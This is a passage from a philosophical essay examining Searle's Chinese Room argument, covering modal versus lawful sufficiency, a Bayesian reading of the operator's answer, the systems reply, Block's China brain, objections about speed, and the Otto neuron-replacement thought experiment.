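Feng concludes that neither Shaffer nor Nute has settled whether line 7 is true. If Feng is right, Searle must meet the same standard and show that a world with syntax and no semantics is possible. He has one advantage over Shaffer, because he has described such a world in some detail, or at least appears to have.

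### The gap inside the imagined world

Searle's story describes a world in which the *operator* doesn't understand Chinese. In a footnote, Feng equates the question of whether the operator understands Chinese with the question of whether there is any semantics in the world Searle imagined. Copeland, Cole and others have long disputed this step.

Let R mean that the program is running in the room, and keep U(x) for "x understands Chinese through the running of the program" and *o* for the operator. The story gives Searle the first of these claims, and he needs the second:

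- ◇(R ∧ ¬U(o)): the program could run without the operator's understanding Chinese.
- ◇(R ∧ ¬∃x U(x)): the program could run without anything's understanding Chinese.

The second claim doesn't follow from the first. Suppose that in every world in which the program runs, the system understands Chinese and the operator doesn't. Then the first claim is true and the second is false. Nute is right that Searle needs only one world, but however many worlds there are, the argument still lacks a step from the operator's not understanding Chinese to nothing else in that world understanding it.

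Nute's reading does help Searle in another way: it weakens the missing premise. Until now Searle has needed the premise that there is no other mind in the room. If he wants to show only that the program isn't sufficient in every possible world, he can say that there *could* be such a room with no other mind in it, which is much easier to believe. Someone who suspects that a virtual person would exist in the room may still admit that one might not. We can picture the man, the rules and the excellent answers, and suppose that nobody there understands the answers.

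We can also picture a working brain without a mind. Feng describes how dualists argue against the view that the mind is physical by imagining zombies, creatures physically just like us but with no conscious experience. They infer that the physical facts don't guarantee the facts about experience. If picturing a working program without a mind proves that programs aren't sufficient for minds, then picturing a working brain without a mind proves that brains aren't either. This is a problem for Searle, who holds that brains cause minds and uses this difference between brains and programs to explain why only brains understand.

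Opponents who think understanding just is a certain kind of computation won't grant Searle that someone could have the computation without the understanding, any more than a glass could contain water without containing hydrogen. People imagined water without hydrogen for centuries because they didn't know what water was, but that didn't make it possible.

### Sufficient by law, or sufficient in every possible world?

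Searle might answer the point about zombies by saying that brains are sufficient for minds in the ordinary scientific sense, whatever happens in other possible worlds. Dropping a stone in an empty room is *lawfully* sufficient for its falling to the floor, because the stone falls in every possible world that has our laws of nature, although it would float in some worlds with other laws. Being a triangle is sufficient for having three sides in a stronger sense, called *metaphysical* sufficiency, because it holds in every possible world, whatever the laws are.

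The distinction makes w₁ easier to assess. Shaffer says that the laws of w₁ allow meaning to emerge there, and he calls the emergence causal. The natural reading is that syntax is lawfully sufficient for meaning *in w₁*. The S5 step then doesn't apply, because the worlds with w₁'s laws aren't all the possible worlds. Similarly, even if stones fall upwards by law in some possible world, it doesn't follow that they do in ours. On this reading, we can accept that w₁ is possible and still hold that syntax isn't metaphysically sufficient for meaning. On Feng's reading, w₁ would refute that claim, but nobody has shown that such a world is possible.

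Hauser separates several views that Searle's phrase "Strong AI" covers, and they differ in the kind of sufficiency they require. "Essential AI" is the view that thinking *is* the right kind of computing. It requires metaphysical sufficiency, because nothing can exist in any possible world without being what it is. This fits Searle's remark that, according to Strong AI, running the right program is "constitutive of" having a mind, and Melnyk also understands Strong AI this way. Hauser uses "AI proper" for the views that computers can think or already do. These views require neither kind of sufficiency, since a computer might think partly because of its circuits, as Searle allows.

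An intermediate view is that, under the actual laws of nature, running the right program always brings about understanding in something. Chalmers holds a view of this type. He thinks that zombies are possible, so he doesn't believe that any physical or computational fact guarantees consciousness in every possible world. But he also thinks that the laws of our world connect consciousness with the right functional organisation, whatever the material. People who hope to create a mind by programming could be content with this view, since they only need the program to work in our world.

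To refute the lawful thesis, Searle needs a world *with our laws* in which the program runs and nothing understands. This is harder to supply by telling a story, because a storyteller can decide what the operator does and which symbols come through the slot, but not what the laws of nature bring about as a result. Someone who describes a dropped stone hanging in mid-air is no longer describing a world with our laws. If a law connects the program with understanding, someone who describes the room running with no understanding in it is no longer describing such a world either, perhaps without realising it.

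The room must also be possible under our laws of nature. Damper notes in an earlier article that impossibility can be logical, physical or practical, and takes Sorensen to mean that only logical impossibility discredits a thought experiment. That rule is reasonable when the target is a thesis about every possible world, but physical impossibility also discredits a thought experiment used against the lawful thesis. Douglas Hofstadter objected in 1980 that the operator would have to work with unimaginable speed and power. His objection probably doesn't rule out the version with paper, because slow answers break no law of nature and a new operator can take over when the old one dies. The version in which one person memorises everything is more doubtful, because a human brain may not be able to store the program.

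One of Searle's arguments concerns causes, not just imaginable worlds. In a 2010 statement quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says that we can specify when two machines are running the same program without mentioning what either is made of. Such a specification, he says, "necessarily leaves out the biologically specific powers of the brain to cause cognitive processes". He is right that it doesn't mention those powers, but a law can apply to things because of a feature they share, regardless of their material. Two pendulums of the same length keep the same time even if one has a lead weight and the other a brass one, and we can specify the length without mentioning either metal.

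Perhaps Searle is right that understanding depends on the brain's chemistry, and doesn't depend on organisation the way a pendulum's timing depends on its length. But that would be a fact about the laws of our world, so he can't also present it as a logical truth about syntax. To keep the logical truth, he has to use "sufficient" in the metaphysical sense, and then he needs a reason to think that brains are sufficient for minds in that sense when programs aren't.

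## The argument read as evidence instead of proof

Searle meant his argument as a proof. In *Scientific American* (1990), he wrote that Strong AI "admits of a simple and decisive refutation", which anyone can try for themselves. In *Minds, Machines and Searle 2*, Harnad (2001) admits that the argument isn't a proof, but says it is still "the only plausible prediction based on what we know".

Most reasonable beliefs are based on evidence that doesn't prove them. Muddy boots in the hall don't prove that someone has been in the garden, but they are a good reason to think so, because we'd be less likely to find them there otherwise. They aren't evidence of this if the owner keeps a muddy pair there all year. So whether the operator's ignorance supports Searle's conclusion depends on what we would expect the operator to say if the conclusion were false.

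### What the operator's answer is worth

Suppose we are undecided between three hypotheses: the operator comes to understand Chinese, the system understands Chinese but the operator doesn't, or nothing in the room understands Chinese. (Someone who believes in virtual persons can put one in place of the system.) The figures in this table are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

| Hypothesis | Our confidence before he answers | Chance that he says "no" | Our confidence afterwards |
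|---|---|---|---|
| The operator understands | 40% | 10% | 6% |
| The system understands | 20% | 100% | 31% |
| Nothing understands | 40% | 100% | 63% |

We ask the operator whether he understands Chinese, and he says no. He is certain to say this if only the system understands, or if nothing does. If he understands, he will probably say yes, but the table includes a one-in-ten chance that he understands without realising it, as Rapaport thinks he does. His "no" leaves 4 of the first row's 40 points and all 60 points in the other rows. Dividing each row's remaining points by the new total of 64 gives the last column.

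The odds between "the system understands" and "nothing understands" were 1 to 2 before he answered, and they are still 1 to 2. The general rule, with P(A | B) for the probability of A given B, is:

P(system | no) / P(nothing | no) = P(system) / P(nothing) × P(no | system) / P(no | nothing)

The last fraction is 1, because both hypotheses lead us to expect the same answer.

The operator's answer supports Searle's conclusion, raising its probability from 40% to 63%. But it raises the probability of the systems reply by the same proportion, and both gain only what the first hypothesis loses. Most of Searle's critics had rejected that hypothesis before anyone questioned the operator, so his answer shouldn't change their minds.

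A defender of Searle could start with much less confidence that the system understands, say 1%. That would be fair if there were a good reason, apart from anything the operator says, to think it doesn't, and Searle's 1980 paper offers several.

### A person and some bits of paper

Searle says he is embarrassed even to answer the systems reply, because he finds it so implausible that a person who doesn't understand Chinese could, together with bits of paper, form something that does. He finds it hard to imagine how anyone not "in the grip of an ideology" could believe this.

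Harnad is an awkward case for him. He edited the journal that published the 1980 paper, and recalls that on first reading it he thought the systems reply was right, since a running program might well be part of a system that understands. Harnad later became one of the few people to defend Searle against that reply.

"Bits of paper" is also a selective description. The papers hold whatever the program needs to discuss any subject as a native speaker would, and the operator has to keep changing them during the conversation. Almost anything looks incapable of thought if we describe it by its dullest ingredients. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologist Steven Pinker ends his discussion of the room with a science fiction story about aliens who learn that human heads are full of meat and can't believe that humans think.

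Some evidence still supports Searle's reaction. Everything we know to understand a language is a living creature with a brain, and no stationery has ever understood anything, so some initial doubt is reasonable. But ordinary stationery is weak evidence about the room, because it has never answered questions like a native speaker.

### Good answers as evidence

Searle accused the systems reply of begging the question because, he argued, its only support is the Turing test, which is itself in dispute. In his view, the operator who has memorised everything contains two systems that both pass the test, though only one understands. This would be a counterexample to the test if we knew that the Chinese system didn't understand, but according to the systems reply, it does.

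In a 1995 exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books, Searle accused Dennett of assuming that a system that behaves as if it had mental states *must* have them. That assumption is too strong, but good answers could be evidence of understanding without guaranteeing it. Similarly, a high temperature doesn't prove that a patient has an infection, but it gives a doctor more reason to suspect one. Harnad allows for this when he restates the view that Searle attacks. In his version, passing the Turing test doesn't guarantee a mind, but no stronger empirical test is available.

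Searle grants part of this. Some critics asked him to imagine a robot whose computer simulates a whole human brain and whose behaviour nobody could distinguish from a person's. He agreed that it would be rational "and indeed irresistible" to credit the robot with mental states, as long as we knew nothing more about it. But if we then found a man inside, following rules to match meaningless symbols, Searle says we would regard the robot as "an ingenious mechanical dummy", because we could now explain its behaviour without supposing it had a mind.

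Read this way, the argument is better than an appeal to implausibility, since evidence often loses its force once we know where it came from. Someone who hears a piano through the wall believes a pianist is next door until he learns that it is a player piano, worked by a roll of paper. He then loses his reason for believing in the pianist, because the roll and the pianist are rival explanations of the music. But if understanding consists in running the right program, the program and the understanding are not rival explanations of the room's answers. Finding the program therefore removes the evidence of understanding only for someone who already rejects that view.

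Searle says we credit dogs and apes with minds for roughly two reasons: we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and we can see that they are made of stuff like ours. The second reason doesn't apply to the room, which should lower our confidence that it understands. But this shouldn't settle the matter, because Searle allows that Martians might have minds even if their brains are made of something else.

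### Stomachs and thermostats

Searle also objects that the systems reply proves too much. He says his stomach, at some level of description, processes information and runs any number of computer programs. If an input, an output and a program in between were grounds for attributing understanding, his stomach, heart and liver would all understand, which is absurd.

Searle anticipates the obvious answer that stomachs take in food, while the room takes in questions. He replies that, from the operator's point of view, the Chinese contains no more information than the food does. He says it is information only to the programmers and interpreters, who could also treat what goes in and out of a stomach as information if they wished.

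Someone could invent a code under which the stomach's secretions count as Chinese sentences, and adjust it until yesterday's secretions spell out sensible answers to yesterday's questions. If she then leaves the code alone and asks something new, she will almost certainly get nonsense. The room's answers to new questions still make sense in ordinary Chinese, which nobody adjusts to fit them. This is a principled difference between the grounds for attributing understanding to the room and to the stomach, though it doesn't show that the room understands.

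Also, defenders of Strong AI claimed only that the right program would be enough for a mind. There is no reason to think that a stomach runs that program, unless running a program is as easy as Searle supposed when he said that his wall was running WordStar.

The objection works better against people who set the standard very low. McCarthy wrote in 1979 that machines as simple as thermostats "can be said to have beliefs". Searle replied that a science of the mind has to explain how minds differ from thermostats and livers, which it can't do if "the mind is everywhere". A critic can meet this reasonable demand by requiring a mind to do much more than a thermostat does, and still think that the room might understand Chinese.

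### Mills, stadiums and telephones

All these reasons draw on a strong feeling that nothing built from such parts could understand anything. People had this feeling long before electronic computers. Leibniz imagined a visitor walking into an enlarged thinking machine and finding only parts pushing one another. In "The Game", which Mickevich published under the name A. Dneprov, the hero draws a similar conclusion from the stadium of students.

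The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two more examples from the 1970s, both aimed at functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by the job it does, not by what it is made of. In 1974 Lawrence Davis imagined a giant robot full of offices, where people connected by telephone do the jobs that parts of the nervous system do when someone is in pain. If a functionalist theory of pain is true, the robot is in real pain whenever the staff do these jobs, whatever they themselves feel.

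Ned Block's 1978 version uses the population of China. Every citizen has a list of telephone numbers. Some citizens start by calling everyone on their lists, and whoever receives a call then calls everyone on their own list. Nobody needs to speak, because only the pattern of calls matters. Block supposes that this pattern matches the neural activity in the brain of someone in pain, and asks whether the nation could plausibly be in pain when none of its citizens is.

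Searle drew on the same feeling when critics proposed a program that would simulate every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagined a man who follows a program to open valves in a huge set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse (a junction between neurons). Searle says neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. As the encyclopedia points out, he is now relying on our conviction that waterworks don't understand anything, as well as on what the man understands.

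As with the operator's answer, we can ask whether we would still have this conviction if the assembly of parts we were looking at did understand something. With brains, it seems that we would. Leibniz's visitor would find nothing like a thought in an enlarged brain either, and the conscious neurons imagined by Cole (1984), in *Thought and thought experiments*, would be just as sceptical that the English speaker they were producing understood anything. We would have the conviction whether or not the whole understood, so it is poor evidence that the whole doesn't.

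Searle denied that his quarrel with Dennett was about intuitions. In their 1995 letters in The New York Review of Books, Dennett predicted that consciousness would remain a mystery until someone found a "dead obvious intuition" about it and showed it was false. Searle answered that he doesn't merely feel inclined to believe he is conscious, and that if it consciously seems to him that he is conscious, then he is.

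That is a strong reply about Searle's own mind. But he can't tell in this way whether a room or a set of pipes understands, since that doesn't depend on how anything seems to him. He feels inclined to believe that they don't, and he says in the same letter that such beliefs often turn out to be false. His examples include common ideas about space and time, which relativity refuted.

### Speed, scale and missing details

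Hofstadter's objection about speed was also about what readers of the story picture. Damper quotes Hofstadter's complaint that Searle asks us to identify with "a non-human which he lightly passes off as a human". An operator who manages one step a second would need almost 32 years to do what a computer running a billion steps a second does in one second. We picture a man at a desk looking things up in a book, when we should perhaps picture generations of clerks producing a single reply.

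Critics disagree about whether speed matters to intelligence. In 1987 Dennett argued that it is essential, because a creature that can't work out what is happening in time to act on it isn't intelligent in practice. Maudlin disagreed, seeing no reason why slowness would prevent a system from thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if we met beings who thought a thousand times faster than we do, this wouldn't show that we don't understand our own languages.

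Pinker compares the room with the Churchlands' man waving a magnet in the dark. Slowing a computation down may stop us from recognising it as understanding, just as the magnet moves too slowly to give visible light. Harnad dismisses the appeal to speed as "ad hoc speculation", which is a fair objection to the claim that a computation becomes a thought once it runs fast enough. But Pinker's comparison can also support the more modest claim that people are bad at judging processes that run at an unfamiliar speed, which is enough to weaken our confidence in the intuition.

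Damper objects that Searle leaves out everything that matters about the program, such as how it stores its knowledge of the world, or how it would cope when someone asked what the question before last had been. He draws on Sorensen's idea of "undersupposing", in which a thought experiment leaves so much unsaid that people fill in the details differently, and then argue as if they had all imagined the same thing. A reader who pictures a phrase book will be sure that the room doesn't understand, while one who pictures a program that follows an argument and changes its mind may be less sure.

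Searle could say that supplying the details is the job of AI researchers, since they claim that a program can understand. Damper rejects this answer because Searle's example programs, which came from Schank's group, had no hope of passing the Turing test. Searle is right if the argument is only about the operator, who is supposed to remain ignorant whatever program he runs. But if we are using the story to judge the system, Damper is right, because that judgement depends on what goes on inside the system.

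Large language models, programs that learn to produce text from huge amounts of human writing, have made it easier to picture a fluent program and possible to question one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when the chatbot ChatGPT was asked in 2024 whether it understood English words, it replied that it did. When asked whether Searle's argument applied to it, it replied that it did not truly understand meaning. Both answers resemble things people have written about computers, so a program trained on that writing might give either one whether or not it understood anything. Its answers are therefore also weak evidence about whether it understands.

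Many philosophers seem to share Searle's judgement of the room. In 2020 about a thousand of them answered a survey question about it, and 67% accepted or leaned towards "doesn't understand", against 18% for "understands". But the question, as it appears in PhilPapers' *Survey questions*, was only "Chinese room: doesn't understand or understands?", which doesn't specify who or what might understand. Cole and the Churchlands all reject Searle's argument, yet Cole could choose "doesn't understand" because he was thinking of the operator, and the Churchlands could because they were thinking of the room.

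Small differences in wording may also affect what people say. *Zombie Intuitions*, a study of a different thought experiment, investigated how logically equivalent descriptions of a case lead people to judge it differently. Researchers could test the Chinese Room similarly, by describing the same system to some people as a man with bits of paper and to others in terms of what the papers record and how they change.

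### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof depends on what someone is claiming. To refute Strong AI in all its forms, Searle has to exclude every possible understander apart from the operator, and the lack of proof that the system understands doesn't do that. To establish Strong AI, its defenders have to give positive reasons to think that a program produces understanding, and a gap in Searle's reasoning doesn't give them one. Someone who isn't trying to prove either claim can still reasonably doubt that the room understands Chinese.

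Some defenders of AI haven't met their burden of proof. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the inventor Ray Kurzweil holds that a system that appears able to understand Chinese "would have to, indeed, understand Chinese", but this only asserts what Searle denies.

In 2002 the AI researchers Herbert Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt conceded that Searle had refuted "logical" Strong AI, the thesis that a program that passes the Turing test *necessarily* understands. But they defended "empirical" Strong AI, which holds that people can program a computer to convincingly meet our ordinary criteria for understanding. As evidence they described three actual programs, and argued that computers learn what words mean by associating them with things they detect through sensory stimuli.

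This is the right kind of argument, because other people can examine the programs. But Simon and Eisenstadt say that nobody can settle the issue without a definition of "understand", and Searle needn't accept theirs. And if the programs learn meanings through contact with the world, their success doesn't show that a program alone is enough for understanding.

Defenders find another kind of support in a story about Otto, a man with a disease that destroys his neurons one at a time. Surgeons replace each neuron with an artificial one, which Searle controls by radio from his room, following a program without any idea what he is doing. The artificial neurons affect the rest of Otto's brain exactly as the old ones did, so he behaves as he always has. It is hard to believe that any one replacement could make Otto stop understanding what he says, which suggests that he never stops.

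Searle could answer that Otto's understanding might fade gradually, as a man can go bald although no single hair makes the difference, and that Otto would go on saying he understood. Anyone who finds it obvious that Otto still understands is relying on an intuition about a case at least as strange as the Chinese Room. The philosopher Paul Thagard has proposed that for every thought experiment in philosophy there is an equal and opposite one. Critics who tell Searle not to trust his intuitions about rooms and water pipes shouldn't put much trust in their own about Otto.
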